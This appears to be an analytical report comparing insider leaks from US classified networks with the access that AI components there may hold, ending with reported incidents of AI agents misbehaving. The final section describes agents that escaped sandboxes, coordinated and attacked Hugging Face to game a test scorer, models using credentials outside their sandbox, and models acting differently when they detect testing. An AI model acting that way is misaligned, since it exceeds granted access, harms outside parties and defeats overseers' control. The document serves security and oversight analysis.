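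Less is public about the access involved in some other cases. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, was indicted in March 2024 and later pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose defense information and to other charges. Prosecutors said he had abused his access to restricted systems to sell information to a foreigner, according to MCAC's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty*. Kevin Luke, a retired Army colonel who had become a civilian employee of Central Command, received a 24-month sentence in February 2026 for disclosing classified information, as Brading reported in *Former Army colonel sentenced 24 months for unauthorized disclosure of classified information*. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, with leaking classified material to a journalist.

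On October 23, 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems integration developer for a CIA contractor. He had a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), a senior official alleged that he had "reached far outside his own duties" and passed secrets to a romantic partner who intended to publish them. No court has tested the accusation. *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (Trotta, 2026) reported that Brinksman's public defender declined to comment.

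The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarizes the FBI's affidavit, which alleges that Brinksman opened five classified reports unrelated to his work between March and October 2026. The journalist published at least five articles containing information that matched the reports. Investigators compared database logs with phone, email and building-access records. They found that at most six people had visited the journalist's page from the government facility during those months. Of those, they identified only Brinksman as having opened all five reports and viewed all five articles.

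If the allegations are true, a developer at an intelligence agency could still use his account to open reports unrelated to his work more than three years after Teixeira's arrest. The logs helped identify a suspect, but he could apparently keep opening such reports for about seven months. An alarm based on volume would have been unlikely to catch him, because he needed only five documents.

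## What the cases show together, and the limits of the sample

No one has published a total for what was accessible from any of the four positions. The table compares the cases using public information, and "unknown" means that no public source gives a figure.

| | agent.btz | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Software on infected machines, with no account of its own | Junior intelligence analyst | Contract system administrator, then analyst | Junior computer technician |
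| Network | Unclassified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS | SIPRNet | NSANet and JWICS | JWICS |
| Permitted reach | Unknown | Two war databases, 250,000 cables and other open SIPRNet pages; total unknown | Internal pages of several agencies and colleagues' drives; total unknown | Intelligence reports on JWICS; total unknown |
| Extended reach | Further machines, infected by thumb drive; number unknown | None shown | Files opened with colleagues' credentials; number unknown | None shown |
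| Taken | Unknown; officials knew of no secrets reaching an enemy | More than 700,000 records | Disputed; 50,000 to 200,000 documents given to reporters by Alexander's estimate, 1.5 million removed by the House Intelligence Committee's | Hundreds of documents; exact number unknown |
| Duration | Start unknown; cleanup took nearly 14 months | About five months | About ten months | About 14 months |
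| Discovery | NSA analysts noticed its signals | An online acquaintance reported her | Newspapers published the files | The documents spread online |

### What recurs

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira could all read far more than their jobs required, but for different reasons. Site owners had left their SIPRNet pages open to Manning. Snowden's administrator privileges let him open his colleagues' drives, and Teixeira's maintenance access also let him read the intelligence on JWICS. An agency could fix any one of these problems and still have the other two.

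The three leakers' activity looked like ordinary work. Manning and Snowden moved large numbers of files in jobs where other people did the same, and Teixeira probably read no more reports than an analyst would. The warning sign in Teixeira's case was that a repairman was reading about Ukraine, which counting files could not have detected.

All three leaks were discovered outside the networks. Logs helped investigators once they had a suspect. Snowden had also planned around the logging. The House Intelligence Committee found that he knew the NSA recorded every action on its standard desktop computers and requested a hybrid workstation whose setup gave him a loophole. These machines were common at the Hawaii site, so he needed no special approval.

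Colleagues noticed more than the software detected. But Snowden had a plausible answer for the one who asked, and the Air Force Inspector General found that Teixeira's superiors kept the full details from security officials.

Agent.btz is the only one of the four cases that monitoring caught. It sent signals out of the network, which no one's job required, and none of the three leakers did anything so conspicuous. The worm may still have been on the network for some time before analysts saw the signals, since the date of the first infection is unknown.

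### Martin and Schulte

Three leakers are too few to rule out coincidence, so two other insiders are worth checking against the pattern. Harold Martin hoarded classified material for years, but no one has shown that he passed it on. Joshua Schulte stole hacking tools from a specialized CIA network.

Between December 1993 and August 2016, Martin worked for at least seven companies as a contractor at various government agencies, including the NSA. He admitted that he had taken classified material since the late 1990s and kept it in his home and car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Investigators seized six bankers' boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices. In the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), prosecutors conservatively estimated the digital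 material at 50 terabytes, which is 500 million pages at their conversion rate of 10,000 pages to a gigabyte. But they had not yet established where the data came from or how much of it was classified, so the total may include a great deal that never belonged to the government.

One of the papers was a Top Secret plan for operations against an enemy of the United States. Its heading restricted it to people with an absolute need to know. Prosecutors said Martin was not directly involved in the operation and had no need to know about it. They did not explain how he got the plan. He may have opened it through his own account or picked up somebody else's printout, so the document is only weak evidence of what he could reach on a network.

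Kaspersky, the Russian company whose researchers had analyzed agent.btz, tipped off the NSA about Martin. Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019) summarizes Kim Zetter's reporting for Politico. A Twitter account tied to Martin sent cryptic messages to two Kaspersky researchers. Half an hour later, hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers offered to auction NSA hacking tools. The researchers contacted the NSA, and investigators looking into the Shadow Brokers found Martin's hoard. Axios reported in January 2019 that he was not believed to have been involved in the auction.

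Officials never found proof that Martin shared the material with anyone, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). The judge who sentenced him to nine years acknowledged there was no evidence that Martin had intended to share it, DW reported. Martin had gone undetected for nearly two decades, and some of the classified material dated from 2016, three years after Snowden's leak prompted the NSA to tighten its controls.

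Schulte was a CIA software engineer. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. Fortune (2024) reported that the leak revealed how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones. After three trials, a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in February 2024, mostly for the leak. The sentence also covered other crimes, including child pornography offenses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

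Prosecutors argued at the first trial that Schulte had used his administrator privileges to restore permissions the agency had revoked, Law & Crime reported. Snowden had to ask colleagues for their credentials when his own account was not enough, but Schulte, according to prosecutors, needed no one's help because he could change his own permissions. A list of a privileged user's permissions is therefore a poor guide to that user's reach if the user can change them.

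### The CIA's review of its own loss

A CIA task force investigated the theft and reported to the agency's leaders in October 2017. Senator Ron Wyden later obtained a redacted excerpt that had been evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) described security on the network where engineers developed the agency's cyber weapons as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator-level passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and most of the sensitive weapons were not compartmented. The network had no effective controls on removable media, six years after Manning had carried files out of her office on discs. The reviewers blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, and a rush to build weapons at the expense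 of protecting the agency's own systems.

The network nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA had put monitoring and other safeguards on its main office network but did not require them on the specialized systems that individual parts of the agency ran themselves. Anyone who assessed the agency by its main network, or by whether its systems had passed their security checks, would have badly misjudged what a software engineer could take.

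The reviewers concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. They could not narrow this nearly 190-fold range because the network did not monitor user activity, and they called their conclusions about the size and timing of the loss educated assumptions. The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later.

Martin and Schulte broadly fit the pattern of the three leakers. Both took material for a long time, or in large amounts, without setting off an effective alarm, and both were discovered through people outside the government. The evidence that access was wider than the job required is clearer for Schulte's network than for Martin, whose accounts have not been publicly described in detail.

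### The cases nobody hears about

The CIA reviewers wrote that "we might still be unaware of the loss" if the thief had given the agency's tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them. They thought the same would be true of the vast majority of data on the agency's specialized systems.

Their admission points to a selection problem in all this evidence. The public learns about an insider mainly when something gets out, so the known cases undercount abuse. They may never include a spy who copies files quietly for years or a clerk who looks up a neighbor's file out of curiosity. They also probably exaggerate how much a typical account can access, because someone whose account gives access to very little cannot cause a famous leak.

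Suppose a network has 1,000 users, of whom 900 can open 5,000 files each and 100 can open 500,000 each. If one in every hundred users in each group copies everything they can open, there will be nine thefts of 5,000 files and one of 500,000. If the public hears only about thefts of more than 100,000 files, it will hear only about the largest. Anyone who took that thief's access as typical would overestimate what most users could open by a factor of 100, and would also miss the other nine thefts.

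The selection problem matters less where many people had the same access. Anyone on SIPRNet could open the State Department cables, so Manning's case shows that an ordinary account there could open a minimum of about 250,000 cables in early 2010. None of the other cases comes as close to measuring a typical account's access. But this minimum covers only one database, and it held only until the State Department cut off SIPRNet users' access to the cables later that year.

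### Millions of cleared people

Known leakers are a tiny fraction of the people with security clearances. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance system, counted 4,243,937 people who were eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, including 1,251,958 at the Top Secret level, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The others had clearances in case they needed access later. The total was higher in October 2012, while Snowden was copying files, at 4,917,751, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*.

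Three leakers among 2.95 million people with access is about one in a million. This estimate is crude, because the leaks happened over 13 years and 2.95 million is the number of people with access on a single day. Many more must have had access at some point during those years, so the true share is smaller. It is fair to conclude that very few people with access have caused a major public leak, since such leaks are hard to miss.

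The same calculation cannot give a rate for quiet theft or improper reading, because nobody knows how many people have done either. Martin, for example, took material for almost twenty years before anyone could have counted him. It would therefore be a mistake to tell a security officer that only one user in a million abuses their access.

Clearance figures also don't measure reach, which depends on people's accounts. Two people with Top Secret clearances may have access to very different collections, and one may have no JWICS account.

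More recent figures are harder to use. ClearanceJobs (2022) noted in August that the 2019 count was still the last one ODNI had released. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives a total of about 5.4 million for October 2022, of whom about 5 million were Defense Department personnel or contractors. The total also includes people eligible for sensitive positions, so it does not show that the cleared population grew by more than a million in three years.

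GAO auditors also checked 28 statistics about the size of this population at seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete. Such errors matter more for managing the clearance system than they do here, because major public leaks would still be very rare even if the total were wrong by half.

### When the amount taken is a minimum

People can copy only the files they can open, so a reliable count of what someone took from one position is also a minimum for how much they could reach from it. Manning copied 700,000 records, so her account could open at least that many. The true figure may be far higher, as it probably is for Teixeira.

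Some of the numbers in these cases are not minimums. The CIA reviewers estimated that the thief took at least 180 gigabytes and at most 34 terabytes, so the upper figure should not be used as a minimum for a CIA engineer's reach.

Martin's 50-terabyte figure has different problems. Some of the data may have been his own, and he collected the rest over two decades as he changed employers and moved between agencies. The total could therefore be much larger than what he could have opened from one desk on one day.

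The disputed figure of 1.5 million documents is a minimum for Snowden's reach only if he touched them all. If his lawyer is right that officials counted files he might have had access to, the figure is an estimate of his reach that could be too high or too low.

### What stayed closed

Even wide access had limits. Manning is not known to have opened anything classified above Secret or protected by a password, and Snowden could not reach some material through his own accounts.

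One barrier in the CIA network may also have held. CIA engineers kept the final versions of their tools and source code in a better-protected "Gold" folder. The CIA reviewers judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though Gold contained newer ones that were easier to exploit. The extra protection may explain why the thief left the folder behind, but so may its size, since several terabytes would have been harder to carry away.

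These examples are evidence that ordinary restrictions can work when they are already in place. They cannot show how often such restrictions work, because an insider who gives up at a password prompt seldom becomes a public case.

The public accounts of these six cases also contain no sign that anyone altered a military order or controlled a weapon. SIPRNet carries operations data as well as intelligence, but the cases are mostly evidence about reading and copying. They do not show that someone who can read a plan of attack could also change it or order the attack. Even someone with permission to edit a plan would not necessarily have the authority to make forces act on it.

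Two insiders did change how systems worked. Snowden accidentally crashed servers that other sites relied on, and prosecutors said Schulte restored his own permissions. Both incidents are evidence that privileged users can interfere with the systems that store and deliver information. Such interference could do serious harm in a war, for example by cutting a headquarters off from its intelligence. But neither man is known to have sent an order.

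The opposite conclusion, that command systems were safe from these people, would be just as weak. The leakers wanted documents, and there is no public evidence that any of them tried to alter an order, so their cases did not test the defenses against doing so. To learn whether an account could issue a false order, an investigator would have to find out which accounts can write to the system that carries orders, and what checks an order goes through before a person or machine acts on it. The inquiries into these cases were mostly about theft and infection, and their public findings do not answer either question.

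## 2024 to 2026: what AI components in classified networks can open

Large language models have run on classified American networks since about the end of 2024. The Pentagon has disclosed a fair amount about which models it uses, but very little about what they can open.

### Models, users and tasks

Anthropic's Claude came first. Palantir, a data company that supplies much of the Pentagon's intelligence software, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting that September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals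 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

By September 10, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that military users of Palantir's Maven software had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

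More models may follow. In May 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7 but names no models. Level 6 is for information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a semi-official term, is for more sensitive material. Some companies had not yet settled the details of their contracts.

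The best-documented use is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and operations data on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and a user can pick one, compare the aircraft or weapons available and order a strike from the same screen. Language models answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help staff decide what they may share with allies. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is spreading to logistics, readiness, supply and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

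In Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency then running Maven, said it had about 20,000 users, four times as many as a year earlier. CSIS gives a similar figure for May 2025 and infers that the total has since reached roughly 80,000. This estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. That rate matches the growth Whitworth reported, but no official source has confirmed that it continued. It is also not known how many of these people use the language models.

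The Department of Defense has certified GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI website, only for sensitive unclassified information, so its much larger user numbers are not evidence of access to SIPRNet or JWICS. The site had more than two million users in one week of September 2026, according to Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

The access settings on the classified side are not public. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, as is its one recommendation. When DefenseScoop asked about a later change in Maven's management, a Pentagon official declined to comment, citing operations security.

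Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. That suggests fairly narrow access. But she was describing Claude, which the Pentagon has since largely replaced, and a tightly controlled part of a network can still hold many documents.

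Engineers can give an AI component access to files in four main ways. It can run with the permissions of whoever is using it, search a combined index through its own account, work as an agent with its own identity and tools, or hold administrator rights. A large system may use several of these at once. Which of them Maven uses, and for which tasks, is unknown.

### Delegated permissions

With delegated permissions, an AI component can open only what its user can open. An analyst logs in and asks a question. The component searches for relevant files and requests each one from the file server, with proof that it is acting for that analyst. The server checks the analyst's permissions and either returns the file or refuses. Another analyst who asks the same question may get a different answer, because the component has read different files.

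During a session, the component is in much the same position as Manning was at her desk near Baghdad. It has one ordinary account's permissions, which may be very wide, and it can read far faster than a person. Across sessions the two differ, because Manning kept the same account for months, while the component may serve thousands of people in a day and briefly take on each person's permissions.

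An AI assistant that acts with its user's permissions also inherits every mistake in them. If a repair technician's account can open intelligence reports, as Teixeira's could, the technician's assistant can open them too. The technician could then ask it for a summary of the war in Ukraine without finding and reading the reports himself.

The assistant may also use access that its user never uses. Manning's teammate Chad Madaras never used the State Department cables, but an assistant set to search everything he could access might have searched them every time he asked a question, without any change in his permissions.

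### A service account over a combined index

A service account belongs to software rather than a person. To make searching faster, designers often have a program use one to open documents in many databases, copy their text and build a single index. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages in the index and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and GenAI.mil uses it on unclassified networks.

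The program has to open a document before it can index it, so if the index serves everyone, the service account needs access to everything any user may read.

A careful designer adds a filter that checks the user's permissions and passes the model only text that user could have opened. But the service account still has access to everything, and the index contains a copy, so a fault in the filter could expose any of it. Removing forbidden passages later, or instructing the model not to reveal them, is much weaker because the model has already received the text.

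The filter also has to keep up with changes to permissions. If it uses a copy of the permissions from Monday, someone who loses access to a compartment on Tuesday can still get answers drawn from that compartment.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NSA and four other agencies, gives a simple example of this kind of excess access, in which a calendar bot can open the details of everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

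Among the leaks, the closest match to an AI component's service account is Snowden's position after he had collected colleagues' credentials. But Snowden had to ask for each set, and any colleague he asked could have refused or reported him. A service account gets the combined access of all its users on its first day, and because that access is officially approved, it counts as permitted reach rather than extended reach.

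### How much wider is the service account's reach?

Let P(u) be the set of documents that user u can open. A component with delegated permissions can reach P(u) in one session with that user. A service account that supports all users, from u₁ to uₙ, must reach at least the union of their sets, meaning every document that one or more of them can open:

P(u₁) ∪ P(u₂) ∪ … ∪ P(uₙ)

It may reach more, for instance if it can also open old files that administrators have closed to all users.

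In a hypothetical network with 1,000 users, each user can open the same 100,000 shared documents, plus 2,000 that no other user can open. One user therefore reaches 100,000 + 2,000 = 102,000 documents. The service account reaches 100,000 + (1,000 × 2,000) = 2,100,000, about 20 times as many.

The ratio depends on how well the network separates its users. In the table, the users and the 2,100,000 documents stay the same, and only the number of documents open to everyone changes.

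| Network | Open to all | Open to each user alone | One user's reach | Service account's reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything open | 2,000,000 | 100 | 2,000,100 | 2,100,000 | 1.05 |
| Partly separated | 100,000 | 2,000 | 102,000 | 2,100,000 | 20.6 |
| Fully separated | 0 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100,000 | 1,000 |

On the nearly open network, a shared component adds speed but very little breadth, because any user could already open almost all of the documents. The parts of SIPRNet that Manning used in early 2010 were probably closer to this case. On the fully separated network, the service account can open a thousand times as much as any person, because it has access to all the compartments the agency sorted people into.

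A badly designed service account can therefore do the most harm on the best-protected network. Comparing the AI component with a typical user would not show this, because a typical user on such a network can open hardly anything.

Real compartments usually have many members, which lowers the ratio. Suppose ten people share each restricted document in the partly separated network. Each user still reaches 102,000 documents, but the network holds only 200,000 distinct restricted documents. The service account reaches 300,000 documents, about three times as many as one user. Document counts are also a crude measure, because a single war plan may matter more than 10,000 weather reports.

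The same calculation applies to editing. If each of the 1,000 users can edit 50 documents of their own, a service account with everyone's editing rights could change 50,000. A search tool does not need those rights, so a designer can leave them out without making the search worse.

Splitting the index also helps. If 20 service accounts each serve a separate group of 50 users from the partly separated network, no account can reach more than 100,000 + (50 × 2,000) = 200,000 documents, less than a tenth of the total. But nobody can then search across groups in one step, and searching across old boundaries is a large part of Maven's appeal.

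This makes Maven's growth important. A strike planner and a supply budget manager probably have access to few of the same restricted files. If one service account supports both, its reach grows with each new data set, even if neither person can see anything new. With delegated permissions, the component can open new data in a session only if the user in that session can. Public evidence does not establish which arrangement Maven uses.

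### Memory between sessions

Delegated permissions can fail to keep users' files apart if the component stores what it reads. Many AI systems keep notes or saved conversations so that users don't have to explain the same task twice. If all users share that memory, material the component read for one user can appear in an answer to another who wasn't allowed to open the original file.

After serving k users of the partly separated network, an AI component with shared memory could draw on 100,000 + 2,000k documents. That is 120,000 after ten users, 200,000 after fifty, and 2,100,000 after all 1,000, the same as for the service account.

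These are upper limits, since the component's memory holds only what it has opened and kept. If it opens 20 documents in each of 1,000 sessions, its memory covers at most 20,000, about one percent of the total. But those are the files people needed for their current work, so they are more useful than a random sample of the same size. Someone who wanted to know what a headquarters was planning might learn more from the memory than from the index.

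A separate memory for each user avoids most of the problem. That memory must also be updated when the user's permissions change, because notes from a compartment remain readable after the user leaves it unless someone deletes them.

Training can have a similar effect. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department would adapt commercial models using its own data, Defense One reported. He did not specify which data. A model can sometimes repeat text it was trained on, and a file server cannot check permissions on information stored in the model. The safe rule would be to let people use such a model only if they are allowed to read everything in its training data.

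### Agents with their own identity and tools

An agent is an AI component that can take several steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. It may have its own account, with permissions that do not depend on who asked for the work. It may also have tools, which are functions for searching a database, editing a file or sending a message.

An agent's reach can be narrower than any user's. On the invented network, an agent that orders spare parts might need 5,000 documents, a twentieth of what every employee can open. But the person who sets up its account may not know which files the job will require, and allowing too many is easier than dealing with complaints when the agent fails.

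Teixeira was in a similar position, since his maintenance account also gave him access to more than his job required. But he could mostly only read files. An agent with editing and messaging tools can also change files and send them on, so what it can do depends as much on its tools as on the documents it can open.

Another difference is that an agent's users may be able to use its access. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few permissions manipulates into doing what they could not do themselves. In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs record this as the trusted agent's normal work.

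An agent can also reach files through another agent. If the parts agent can request any file from a records agent that can open 300,000, the parts agent can in effect reach those too. An inspector who checked only the parts agent's own account would count 5,000.

It is unclear how common such agents are in the military. The War Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in its first five months. Yet an official told Vincent in September 2026, "I can't build agents," and complained that the site could not work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. The department may be counting saved sets of chatbot instructions, which have no tools or accounts of their own, though that is a guess. On the classified side, Maven's Agent Studio feature offers assistants with their own information and tools, but their permissions are not public.

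Weapons are the most serious case. A person can order a strike from Maven's screen, so the software beneath a language model can already transmit that order. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude was not connected to "effectors" and could not issue a weapon command. Her account is good evidence of how the Pentagon deployed Claude, but not of what tools the replacement models have.

### Administrator rights

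An AI component with administrator rights could install updates, create accounts or change other users' permissions. There is no public evidence that a language model holds such rights on a US classified network. Granting them would be attractive, though, because maintaining thousands of machines is slow and repetitive.

Snowden held this kind of position when he installed a patch in Hawaii and cut off several NSA sites. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent in a similar position, which installs security patches and can write to any part of the file system. A dishonest employee outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.

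Unlike Snowden, who worked in one building and installed one patch, an AI component could make the same change on every machine it manages within minutes. But engineers can divide a program's rights more finely than an employee's. For example, they might let it install only patches that someone has already tested and approved, and never let it delete a log.

The union calculation is of little use for a component that can edit permissions, because the component could give itself access to files it couldn't open before, much as Joshua Schulte allegedly restored his own permissions at the CIA.

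### Official guidance on permissions for agents

The NSA (2026) announced on April 30 that it had joined the Australian guidance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centers of Britain, Canada and New Zealand also helped write it. The guidance is for governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and it is not binding on the Pentagon's networks.

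Their central recommendation is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend that organizations:

- give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and refuse access to any agent missing from a central register
- limit its permissions to the minimum for the task
- issue temporary credentials for sensitive actions, which expire when the job is finished
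- check permissions again at each request, and not only when the agent starts
- prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs
- require a person's approval before any action that would be costly to get wrong.

These measures deal with many of the weaknesses above. Checking each request stops an agent from using permissions it no longer has. Giving the agent its own identity lets an investigator tell whether the user or the agent opened a file, which is impossible if the log contains only the user's name.

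The hardest recommendation to apply is giving each component only the access its task requires, because a component whose task is to search everything needs access to everything. Pentagon officials had the same difficulty in 2011 with general intelligence analysts. Delegated permissions partly avoid this problem by tying each search to a particular user, but the search can still reach everything that user's account can.

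The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents away from all classified documents. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy included an "Agent Network" for planning campaigns and managing battles, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The advice would apply to software that helps run a battle, though largely not to a chatbot that only answers questions.

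Software also needs formal approval, known as an authority to operate, before it can run on a department network. That review is a natural time to check what a component's accounts can open. DefenseScoop reported that a directive moved responsibility for Maven's approval from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Michael's research and engineering office. That office has also led the push to bring in more AI models, so it now has to judge the security of a system it wants to expand.

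Stanley called these approvals a bottleneck and said the process, from inviting proposals to final approval, could take 18 months. His office is testing AI tools to speed it up. Someone still has to work out which files each component needs, and a faster review could leave less time for that, though much of the delay may be unnecessary paperwork.

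## Where the comparison with human insiders holds and fails

The leaks bear on AI only through an argument, which people often leave unstated:

1. Some single positions on classified networks have had very wide reach.
2. An AI component on such a network holds a position.
3. It may therefore have wide reach.
4. If it is misaligned, or if an outsider hijacks it, it could therefore do wide harm.

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

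The claim about past positions has the best support, though the evidence is mainly about reading files. It supports the claim only for some positions, because famous leaks tend to come from accounts with unusually broad access.

An AI component holds a position in the relevant sense, since it acts through an account whose permissions a server checks. It may therefore have wide reach, but this is only a possibility, because its actual reach depends on the access design its engineers chose, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. The leaks give a reason to expect too much access rather than too little. A repair technician could read intelligence on Ukraine because nobody had separated permission to repair the systems from permission to read what they held, and someone now has to make the same separation for software.

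Whether a position's reach leads to harm depends on its holder's disposition, meaning how likely they are to abuse that reach, which cannot be estimated from the leaks. Very few people with access to classified information have caused a major leak. How AI models use their access is a separate question, and the evidence on it is recent.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning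 and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an AI evaluation group, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

At first, the agents were permitted to reach only their own sandboxes and a shared service for installing software. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that by July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines. On July 19 agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment.

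Manning and Teixeira took their main material within their permitted access, whereas the OpenAI agents went beyond theirs. A list of what the agents' accounts could open would have shown little to worry about. Snowden, the nearest human case, extended his access by asking colleagues for credentials. The agents used previously unreported software flaws and credentials that strangers had left exposed online. A list of permissions may therefore be a poor guide to everything a capable agent can reach.

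The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their assignment. None of the three leakers had a motive like this, which is closer to that of an employee who breaks rules to meet a deadline.

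Some readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong blamed the benchmark, which told agents to hack and then gave many of them nothing they could hack. The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and about 95 percent of the agents involved ran a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release.

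But an earlier incident began with office work. According to OpenAI, an agent working on a spreadsheet task on May 8 needed files it could not reach, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through the same software service to get online. Impossible requests are common in any office. An analyst might ask the AI component for a report that does not exist or that the component has no permission to open.

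Other LessWrong readers disputed that the investigation was independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR's team spent six days at the company and could not run the main model. These limits weaken the conclusions about motive more than the account of the break-in, which OpenAI described in detail against its own interest and which Hugging Face had disclosed first.

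### How often models misuse access

One incident is not enough to estimate a rate, and the available rates vary widely. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent.

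Mythos 5.2, a newer version, did much better than Mythos 5 in a different test. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026) also reported the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

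When monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found one class of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it checked. The model took these actions to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions.

Much of the gap between 39 percent and 0.01 percent probably comes from opportunity. The sandbox test offered every model a way out, while most ordinary requests give a model no reason to look for one. Even at just under 0.01 percent, an AI component that answered a million requests a day could take such an action up to 100 times a day. The crude figure of one major leaker per million people with access can't be compared with these rates, because it is a count of people over years, while the rates are per response or per test run.

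The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent has no parallel among human insiders. An agency cannot change its analysts' character overnight, but by replacing a model it can change the disposition behind every position that model held. The new disposition could also be worse. Figures for Claude are weak evidence about the models that have mostly replaced it on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers examined internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, they connected those signs to a choice the model made, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without one, nobody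 can tell whether the 3.1 percent is too low or too high.

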